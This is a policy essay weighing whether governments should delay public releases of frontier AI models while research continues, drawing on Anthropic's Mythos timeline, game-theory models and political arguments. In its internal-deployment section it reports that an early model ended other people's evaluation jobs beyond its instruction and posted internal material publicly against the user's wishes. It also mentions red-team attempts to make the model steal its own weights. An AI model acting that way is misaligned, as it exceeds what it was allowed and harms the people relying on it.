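# Slowing AI product releases without slowing frontier research

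## Two races and the stages of a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The companies sell access to their models, and governments treat the strongest ones as a source of national power. One proposal in AI governance is for a government to slow the release of new models through regulation but leave research on them alone. Supporters hope this would ease the commercial pressure on safety work without giving a rival state an advantage.

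That hope depends on distinguishing between at least two competitions that the phrase "the AI race" tends to lump together. They have different players and different prizes.

### The commercial race

Companies compete for customers, revenue, investment and attention. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts the possible buyers into four groups: businesses, consumers, governments, and the AI company itself, which can use its own models to earn money indirectly, for instance by targeting advertisements better. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious and ask about safety. Consumers often know much less about what they are getting, and outsiders can barely see how a company uses its own models.

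Technical leads in this market are short. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of leader after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

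An AI company that takes the lead can gain revenue quickly. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable through the autumn of 2025, then Google became the company to beat, and by spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses thanks to its coding tool. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 revenue target of $30 billion a year eight months early. Companies can also lose this revenue quickly, and several business customers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

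Put those figures together and the pressure is easy to see. A company that holds a finished model back for two months may miss the entire period in which that model would have been the best on sale. (Topping an index is not the same as winning contracts, of course, and the jumps between one leader and the next have become smaller.)

### Interstate competition

Governments compete over the military, intelligence and economic power that AI gives them. Nobody has settled exactly what the finish line is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of a race, and its editors point to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone.

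Still, some capabilities matter more to a state than others. A model that finds and exploits software flaws is useful to an intelligence service and to anyone defending a power grid. CNAS notes that US military operations already use AI, and that a dominant capability could shift the balance of power. It adds that a country whose firms hold a large share of the world's AI market gains economic leverage over the countries that depend on them.

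A state can obtain these capabilities in several ways, most of which do not involve a product launch. It can buy access, test models before release, or join a developer's limited-access programme, which is open to selected outsiders but not the public. Rival states can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), "distil" the model by training their own on its answers, or build on open-weight models, which anyone may download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the lag is six to seven months in cyber skills, where a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, leads the open-weight group.

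The two races are connected in a few ways. Sales help pay for the computing power that research needs. Axios reports that OpenAI's finance chief has privately questioned whether the company can fund future computing contracts if revenue does not grow faster. Sales abroad also add to a country's leverage. But selling a model exposes it to distillation, and Anthropic says it has found large-scale distillation attempts aimed at training competing models in authoritarian countries. Both races also reward haste. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

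### From training run to product

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because the company published a lot about what happened to the model before the public could buy anything comparable.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's test results, also describes a "helpful only" version that lets testers see what the model can do without safeguards.

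Testing runs alongside training. With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot as soon as it looked ready. Mythos Preview seemed so capable during training that the company first restricted it to a small group for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team replayed a week of requests from the company's coding work, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent hostile goals, and Anthropic ended the restriction.

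Internal use, the stage at which a developer's own staff or AI agents put the model to work, began on 24 February 2026 and also served as a test. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it ended all the similar jobs that other people were running. An early version also posted internal material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour window missed the most worrying behaviour, which surfaced only in monitored internal use. The company then adjusted the training several times, so the model in use in February was not the final one. Any rule that starts a clock "after training" therefore has to allow for training that continues during internal use.

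Developers normally use a new model internally before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes this period as lasting weeks or months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic held it back from general sale because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company made this decision itself, and its formal safety policy did not require it.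 Government bodies were among the outside testers, and Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Public release came on 9 June, with a different model of the same class. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, as Nolan (2026) reported, which gives some idea of what a place at the frontier is worth. (A US government order interrupted sales later that month.)

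Developers keep updating a model after its release. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists an update from 11 June, two days after launch. Anthropic changed the safeguard against using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models so that flagged requests went to an Opus model. A developer can also update a model silently, without a new name or an announcement, and customers may never notice.

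### Cadence, lag and gap

Three measures describe how a developer moves models through these stages. Release cadence is how often it releases new models. Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the best model in use inside the company and the best one the public can use. Anthropic's announcements and Epoch AI's release dates give this timeline for the first half of 2026:

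| Date | Event | Days since first internal use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's strongest model on public sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 goes on sale | – | Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 | Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces limited access | 42 | Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 goes on sale | 51 | Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 goes on sale | 93 | Opus 4.8 |
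| 2 June | Anthropic widens limited access | 98 | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale | 105 | Fable 5 |

Releases were frequent and becoming more so, with 70 days between the first two Opus releases, then 42, then 12 until Fable 5. The lag was longer, at 105 days, but that figure measures how long a level of capability was unavailable to the public, rather than a particular model. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so its own lag has no end date. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay critical of such delays, put it at "4 months and counting".

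How often a company releases models and how long each model waits for release can vary independently. Anthropic sold two new models to the public while it kept a stronger one back. Limiting how often companies may launch models would therefore have a quite different effect from making each model wait.

The gap is harder to measure. On CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Opus 4.6 was the best model available to Anthropic's ordinary customers for seven weeks. Fable 5 then closed most of the gap for everyday work but almost none of it in cybersecurity, because it routes those requests to Opus 4.8, which is far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits.

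Waiting probably did commercial harm too, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale on 23 April, and it scores 161.3 on Epoch's index against 161.0 for Fable 5, a difference well inside the margin of error. OpenAI had therefore been selling a model of about the same overall level for nearly seven weeks before Fable 5 came out.

Long lags before release are not new, but the reason for them may change. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in that study, half expected companies to restrict models capable of AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

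### The proposal

Under this policy, a government would forbid developers from releasing a new frontier model to customers or the public until a fixed time has passed or the developer has met a stated condition. Developers could still train and study the model, use it internally, and give limited access to government agencies and other selected outsiders.

A rule of this kind is a market-entry gate. Applied to the Mythos case, it would have left everything Anthropic did with Mythos Preview lawful, and only the sale of new models to the public would have had to wait. For the proposal to do what its supporters want, a number of things have to be true:

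1. Competition over launch dates really does squeeze safety work. If companies cut tests short for other reasons, or don't cut them short at all, a later launch relieves nothing.
2. Developers spend the extra time on safety and do not simply move their people to the next model.
3. Research can carry on at the same pace when revenue from new models arrives later.
4. A government can get the capabilities it needs while the public goes without them. The Mythos case suggests that it can, at least when the developer is willing.
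5. Lawmakers can define a release in a way that holds up. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 without ever becoming a public release, and at some size that description stops being convincing.
6. Enough of the danger arrives with public release for a gate at that point to matter, and a wider internal–public gap does not create worse dangers of its own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies' internal choices today shape what the public gets tomorrow.
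7. Customers do not just go to developers beyond the rule's reach, including those whose open-weight models are a few months behind.

People who disagree about the proposal mostly disagree about items on this list, and they fall into three camps. The first would slow public releases and leave research alone, because they think launches create the pressure and a state's strength doesn't depend on what its consumers can buy. The second considers fast release a national strength because it brings revenue, wide adoption and foreign customers. The third would act during development and internal use, before release, and warns that delaying only the public's access leaves the most capable systems in the hands of a few people nobody else can check.

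## The case for slowing releases and leaving research alone

The first camp begins with a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose a developer takes another month to test a finished model and its rivals don't wait. The developer loses customers to them, and the public is not much safer, because a less tested model of about the same strength is on sale anyway. A manager who expects this will skip the extra month, even if they think the testing is worthwhile. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites as a sign of this pressure the complaint by Jan Leike, who resigned as head of OpenAI's safety team, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

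If a rule requires every developer to complete a set amount of testing before launch, none loses customers by doing it. The state gives up very little, since training, internal use and government access all continue. Supporters can also argue that a later release delays rival countries' copies, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it.

### Two firms and eight weeks

A small example shows how the incentives work. Two firms finish training similar models on the same day and share a market worth 100. If one launches at least a week before the other, it takes 75 and leaves 25. If they launch together, they get 50 each. Testing removes flaws that would otherwise cost the firm money in refunds, lawsuits or lost reputation. After *t* weeks of testing, a firm expects to lose

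20 × 0.5^(*t*/4)

from the flaws that remain. The loss halves every four weeks, from 20 with no testing to 10 after four weeks and 5 after eight.

Suppose both firms plan to test for eight weeks, so each expects to earn 50 − 5 = 45. If one firm tests for seven weeks instead, its flaws would cost slightly more, about 5.9, but it would launch first and earn 75 − 5.9 = 69.1, while its rival would earn 25 − 5 = 20. The rival can do far better by cutting its testing to six weeks, which then gives the first firm good reason to cut to five.

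| Both firms test for | Each earns | A firm that cuts one more week earns | Its rival then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 45.0 | 69.1 | 20.0 |
| 4 weeks | 40.0 | 63.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 week | 33.2 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| 0 weeks | 30.0 | – | – |

Cutting a week always brings in 25 more in sales and never costs more than 3.2 in extra flaws, so the firms keep undercutting each other until neither tests at all. Each then earns 30. Neither can earn more by changing course alone, since a firm that went back to testing would come second and earn less than 25. Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one.

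If a law requires at least eight weeks of testing, neither firm can undercut the other, so both launch on the same day and each earns 45. Both would vote for this law, even though either would have broken a voluntary promise to test for eight weeks, since it would earn 69.1 by breaking it. But neither firm tests for longer than the law requires, because one that took ten weeks would launch second and earn about 21.5. The legal minimum is therefore also the maximum in practice, so a lot depends on whether the regulator picks a good number.

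The result depends on several assumptions, especially the size of the prize for launching first. Competition pushes firms to drop testing entirely only when launching second earns much less than launching first. If the first firm took only 65 and the second got 35, a firm whose rival did no testing could test for twelve weeks, launch second and still earn 32.5, which is more than the 30 it would earn by also skipping testing.

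The two firms also finish training on the same day. If one finishes a week earlier and both then test for eight weeks, the early firm still launches first and takes 75. So under a minimum testing period, the firms race to finish training instead of racing to launch, and they may skip other precautions to finish first.

The example also assumes a closed market, in which no foreign firm or open-weight model takes customers away during the eight weeks, and waiting itself costs nothing. A regulator therefore can't use it to decide how long a delay should last, since twelve weeks would give each firm 47.5 and sixteen would give more. If every week of delay cost each firm 1 in lost sales, the best common period would be seven weeks. Finally, the example assumes that the firms spend the delay on testing and that the testing keeps finding flaws.

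The most important assumption is that harm begins only at release. Suppose instead that half of the original 20 in expected losses comes from earlier problems, such as thieves stealing the model's weights, and that testing before launch does nothing about them. The eight-week rule then raises each firm's payoff from 30 to 37.5, half the earlier improvement. If every extra week of internal use also adds 1 in expected losses, each firm ends up with 29.5, slightly less than the 30 it would have earned in the race. The third camp's case rests on this possibility.

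The figure of 20 includes only the firm's own losses from flaws. It leaves out harm to everyone else, which firms ignore when they decide how long to test. Including that harm would strengthen the case for the rule.

### Why rivals cut corners

The worry about racing is older than today's AI companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

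Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. On the other side, the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the risk balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team picks a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

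Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent once each of the two fully hostile teams learns its own capabilities, or those of both teams. This is a concern for any release rule that requires companies to announce what they have ready and when they will launch it.

Under the same formula, a binding rule that forced both teams up to full safety would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, without changing its even chance of winning. But in this model the prize comes from building the AI, and nobody sells anything. If the real race works the same way, restricting product releases would not stop it. The proposal works only if the prize comes from releasing the AI.

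*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a race between scientists who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it and claiming priority. Waiting improves the work but raises the chance that somebody else gets there first. The paper shows that this game has a single equilibrium when two researchers are evenly matched. A company with a finished but unannounced model is in much the same position. It doesn't know whether its rival has anything ready, so it has reason to shorten its testing, though not necessarily to abandon it. This outcome is more believable than one in which testing falls to zero.

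There is good evidence that scientists behave this way. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures that scores every entry for quality. They used each protein's known features to predict how much attention its structure would attract, then compared the most promising projects (90th percentile) with the least promising (10th). The most promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

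Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins were simply harder to work with by looking at publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain it. If AI companies behave like structural biologists, the models with the most at stake will get the most hurried testing. Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, but a repair usually required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The comparison probably overstates the waste, because a developer can patch a model far more cheaply than a biologist can redo a protein structure, but a patch doesn't help people the flaw has already hurt.

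Not every industry races to the bottom in this way, even though drug companies, for example, also want to release products early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute the difference mainly to regulation, liability and customer pressure, which make selling an unsafe drug expensive and so raise the "bottom". The three, all at OpenAI at the time, thought these forces were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

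Askell and colleagues also distinguish cooperating on safety from ceasing to compete, and the whole proposal depends on this distinction. Companies can all keep to the same testing standard and still try to beat one another at research. An enforced waiting period makes such cooperation easier because it reduces both what a company loses by behaving well while others don't and what it gains by cheating.

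Askell and colleagues note that the argument assumes launching first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's work and the market's response. In today's AI market, the evidence is mixed. A new leader can win revenue quickly, but some business customers can still switch to a better product that arrives two months later. Askell and colleagues also warn that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, so a national rule might just lead governments to compete to offer the weakest one.

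### What waiting teaches

Another argument for delay has nothing to do with racing. If a new technology might be harmful and people who depend on it can't easily give it up, it may be better to spread it slowly and see whether it causes harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this argument.

In their economy, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability μ that the new technology leads to a disaster, and if the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become less worried. Their estimate falls at the rate

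dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ measures how soon a disaster would show up if there were going to be one. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster right now, times the chance of being stuck, times everything the sector would then lose.

In this model, adoption should ideally start slowly and speed up later. If the technology improves faster, it can be best to adopt it more slowly, because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. Companies adopt it too early because they bear only some of the damage.

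In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) considered an example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and an average wait of twenty years before it would appear. Full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology improved by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 per cent. They stress that nobody really knows what these numbers should be. In the same example, an eight-week wait lowers the estimated risk only from 20 per cent to 19.9. The model therefore supports spreading a technology over decades, but it gives little support for a short pause before each launch, unless testers in those weeks learn much faster than society does in the model.

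Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the technology keeps improving, and that people keep learning about its dangers, however few sectors use it. The assumption about improvement is what the first camp hopes is true of AI research. The assumption about learning is harder to accept, because Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview by using the model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from the passage of time and from using the technology on a larger scale. Their regulator doesn't know how much the company has privately learned, or exactly how far its interests differ from the public's. The policy that does best in the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, with each new cap based on what has become public so far. The company can choose any pace within the cap, and may well go slower if it expects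 to learn something worth waiting for. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies that do best in the worst case, this is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace.

Applied to AI releases, that looks more like releasing a system in stages, to a thousand users and then a million, than delaying a full release by eight weeks. This poses a problem for the first camp, because "scale" in this model can mean development as well as deployment. A cap that covers only sales to the public, while a company runs as many copies as it likes internally, leaves out part of what the regulator should limit under the model.

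### What happens to the national lead

Opponents of almost any AI rule warn that it will hand the lead to China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the three assumptions it says the belief depends on: that a lead won through speed lasts, that safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and that getting there first with few safeguards makes a country safer.

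The strongest evidence is on whether leads last. In a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI. Costs fell, developers published their models, and researchers took their know-how with them when they changed jobs. Chinese companies were catching up while their government required security assessments before public launch. According to Abiri, Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. This shows that a country can gain ground while it holds back its own products, though it doesn't prove that such rules are harmless.

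Some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, Abiri cites a survey about digital assets, a different market, to show that investors welcome clear rules. Short leads can also be an argument against waiting. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, an eight-week delay uses up nearly half the time in which a company has something better to sell. The delay does not hurt the state's own use of the model in the same way, because a model already running inside the company or a government agency is just as capable before its launch as after.

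Abiri argues that regulated development need not stop research, but doesn't propose a release rule and says the article is not an argument for any particular form of regulation. Abiri cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on how to continue experiments with recombinant DNA after a voluntary pause. Asilomar put conditions on the research itself, so it fits the third camp's approach better than the first's. Abiri does offer the first camp an answer to one objection, that any safety rule throws away a lasting national lead.

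Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, comes closer to proposing an actual gate on releases. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the United States should treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wants this power limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism.

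Amodei is just as firm about keeping democracies ahead, mainly by denying advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to their adversaries. In 2023, as Abiri recounts, Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. So the essay shares the first camp's basic combination of a check on releases and continued work at the frontier. (Anthropic has a commercial interest here, of course. A company that already spends heavily on testing gains when its rivals have to do the same.)

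But Amodei sets no waiting period and no limit on how often a company may launch. A model that passed its tests on Monday could go on sale on Tuesday. In the two-firm example, neither firm could win by testing less, but both would still want to pass first, because the first to pass would still take 75. Amodei goes beyond the first camp in one respect, by requiring companies to protect their models' weights from theft, a danger that exists well before any release. He also leaves room for much tougher rules if AI systems come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material.

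## The case that fast release is itself national strength

The second camp doubts that a government can slow the commercial race without also losing ground to other countries. On this view, most of the power a country gets from AI comes from wide use, which makes its firms and workers more productive and leads foreign customers to rely on its technology. A rule that keeps a model off the market would then weaken the state as well as the company, even if the unreleased model helped an intelligence service.

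Some people who see fast release as national strength argue from economic history and care most about productivity at home. Others, including people who have shaped Donald Trump's AI policy, measure success by market share abroad. Politicians often treat the two arguments as one, but a delay of a few weeks matters much more to the argument about market share than to the one about productivity.

### How technology made countries powerful

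Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that how much a country gained from past industrial revolutions depended more on spreading new technology through its whole economy than on inventing it first.

The argument starts from general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which are useful in nearly every industry but take a long time to produce their full benefits. Electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing productivity, because firms had to rearrange their factories, workers had to learn new skills, and engineers had to invent supporting machinery such as the steam turbine.

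Countries go through this process at different speeds, and Ding thinks the main reason is "skill infrastructure", meaning education, training and the links between institutions. In a 2026 interview with UBS, Ding said to look for a wide pool of people who can do good-enough AI engineering, and for channels that carry knowledge from leading laboratories to places like a small business in the Midwest. A country that has these grows faster for longer, even if the key inventions came from elsewhere. Its wealth then brings other kinds of power. Ding told ChinaTalk that economic power is the most "fungible" kind, since a state can turn it into military strength.

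One of the book's cases is the contest between the United States and Japan over computing. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. The United States pulled ahead instead, despite the dot-com crash. Ding argues that this happened because computers and software spread more effectively through the American economy. The United States trained large numbers of software engineers and could hire from a global pool of talent, while Japan was much more inward-facing.

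Schneider and Mittelsteadt applied this to AI in 2023 in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*. Like Abiri, they expected any American lead in algorithms to be brief. They thought lasting advantage would have to come from use, so "diffusion, not development" was the bottleneck. They wanted light regulation and opposed licensing in particular, because it would keep firms out of the market and probably shift sales to Chinese competitors. But much of their evidence on licensing concerns occupational licenses, which permanently reduce the supply of workers, while an eight-week wait before a launch is temporary.

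The second camp takes from Ding's theory the premise that wide use makes a country powerful. The theory gives much less support to the camp's conclusion that new models must come out quickly. Nothing in the computing case depended on whether a particular chip or program went on sale in March or in May.

### Winning by market share

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI and crypto "czar", also uses the word "diffusion", but to mean sales. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies held about 80 per cent of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. On another occasion, MeriTalk reported, he applied the 80 per cent figure to the world's computing power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, likewise said "the metric is market share" in Axios'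 *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

US policy follows the same idea. Under an executive order on exporting American AI, groups of companies can offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data, models, security and software applications. By July 2026 they had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Packages that the government selects may get federal financing, faster review of export licences and help from US diplomats.

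In June 2026 the government seemed to change direction when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks replied that Trump had promised to win the race by favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

About three weeks later, Sacks had a new example when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with data-centre bans and a push for federal approval of releases, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, less than five weeks after the order to Anthropic, so the American delays can hardly explain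 how good it was and could at most affect who bought it.

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for fast release in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He argues that rivals copy AI innovations within months and that people always want the most advanced model they can get, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He concludes that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with technical staff, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access.

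This position is closer to the first camp's than it sounds. Zuckerberg agrees that a government should see new models early and perhaps have "some period of advantage" in using them. He also concedes that if America's lead grew beyond a few months, taking more time over new risks might lead to safer solutions. So much of the disagreement is over how long the lead is. In 2026 the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, so an eight-week wait would use up most of the lead.

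(Zuckerberg has a second objection, which has little to do with China. The essay calls it the most dangerous scenario when leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta, of course, plans to offer free versions to billions of people and charge those who want more computing power, so a rule aimed at public release would hit its business directly.)

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that AI companies have been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging", and that this pressure has helped drive AI's rapid progress. Sacks had said much the same a year earlier about five American companies competing at the frontier, in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The frequent changes of leader on Epoch AI's index are consistent with this claim, but they would also be consistent with progress that came mostly from cheaper computing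 and better algorithms. If Levie is right, a delay does more harm than the lost weeks alone, because it also weakens the pressure on competitors to improve.

### Does adoption wait for the newest model?

If national strength depends on wide use of AI, it matters whether firms are limited by the available models or by something else. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models. Over nearly the same period, the share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a related Census survey, found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions.

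Firms that buy the same models also differ in how much they use them. *From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the tenth of OpenAI's business customers that use its models most with those in the middle. In January the heaviest-using firms generated 2.6 times as much text and code per active user, and by June 8.3 times as much. The company suggests that access alone may not be enough, and that firms also need training, shared ways of working and well-organised data. This is very close to what Ding's theory predicts.

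*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) draws the same lesson for policy. It argues that for most work in factories, hospitals and banks, a model close to the frontier can bring large gains if firms build it deeply into what they do. Klaassen and McDonald accept that tiny improvements could decide some military contests, but a release rule would not affect the military's access. They also believe that China may be years ahead in deployment, whereas Ding thinks the United States has the stronger position and a "much larger margin to fail". They differ partly because Klaassen and McDonald look at industrial robots and automated ports, while Ding looks at cloud computing and digital business records, which the newest AI depends on more directly.

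The second camp can reasonably reply that surveys of whether firms "use AI" are a poor guide, as Ding also says, and that averages can hide sudden changes. OpenAI reports that weekly users of its Codex agent in corporate legal work grew 108-fold after February, and such agents depend on models that can carry out long tasks. The company doesn't give the starting number, which may have been tiny, or separate the effect of better models from the effect of better software around them. Hao Chen, who studies Chinese AI policy at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that progress at the frontier and wide adoption should reinforce each other. Factory robots, for instance, still need models that understand the physical world.

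A new model could matter a great deal to adoption if it makes a new kind of work possible, but probably matters little if it does the same work somewhat better, at least while so many firms barely use the old one.

### What eight weeks would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that better AI adds one per cent to a country's output every year, and that a rule delays every new model by eight weeks. The country is then always using the models it would otherwise have had eight weeks earlier, so its output is lower by eight fifty-seconds of one per cent, or about 0.15 per cent. That is a significant sum in a large economy, but the loss does not build up, because the tenth model arrives eight weeks late just as the first one did.

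If Levie is right and the rule also slows progress by a tenth, each year adds only 0.9 per cent. After ten years the country is a little over one per cent behind, and the gap is still growing. Nearly all of that loss comes from slower progress rather than from the wait. This is why the first camp insists that research must continue at full speed, and why it matters so much whether selling later would leave companies with less to spend on research.

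A delay could also help adoption if developers used it to prevent accidents. Ding told UBS that one high-profile failure could set AI back by years, and that more prudent rules might have led some countries to use more nuclear power in the long run. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States, and they regard rigorous outside testing as a condition for wide use in democracies. But their argument supports a delay only if it is used for good tests, since a company that holds back a finished model for eight weeks and learns nothing about it gives nobody a new reason to trust it.

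The second camp has a stronger case on market share, which can change faster than productivity. A customer choosing a supplier this month cannot buy a model that comes out in two months. The loss lasts only if that customer then stays with the rival, and the evidence on this is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that users tend to stay with the first model to solve a real problem, because they build habits and software around it. But in a survey of 237 chat users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), fewer than one in five relied on a single service. Meta's share of open-model use on the platforms covered by *The ATOM Report* (2026) fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August.

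Customer loyalty can also protect the companies that have to wait. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter in mid-2025, although open models reached roughly 90 per cent of their performance at a fraction of the price. Customers who will pay that much extra to avoid switching are unlikely to leave over a few weeks' delay. The danger is losing new customers and new uses, which have no supplier yet.

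### Does market share give a state leverage?

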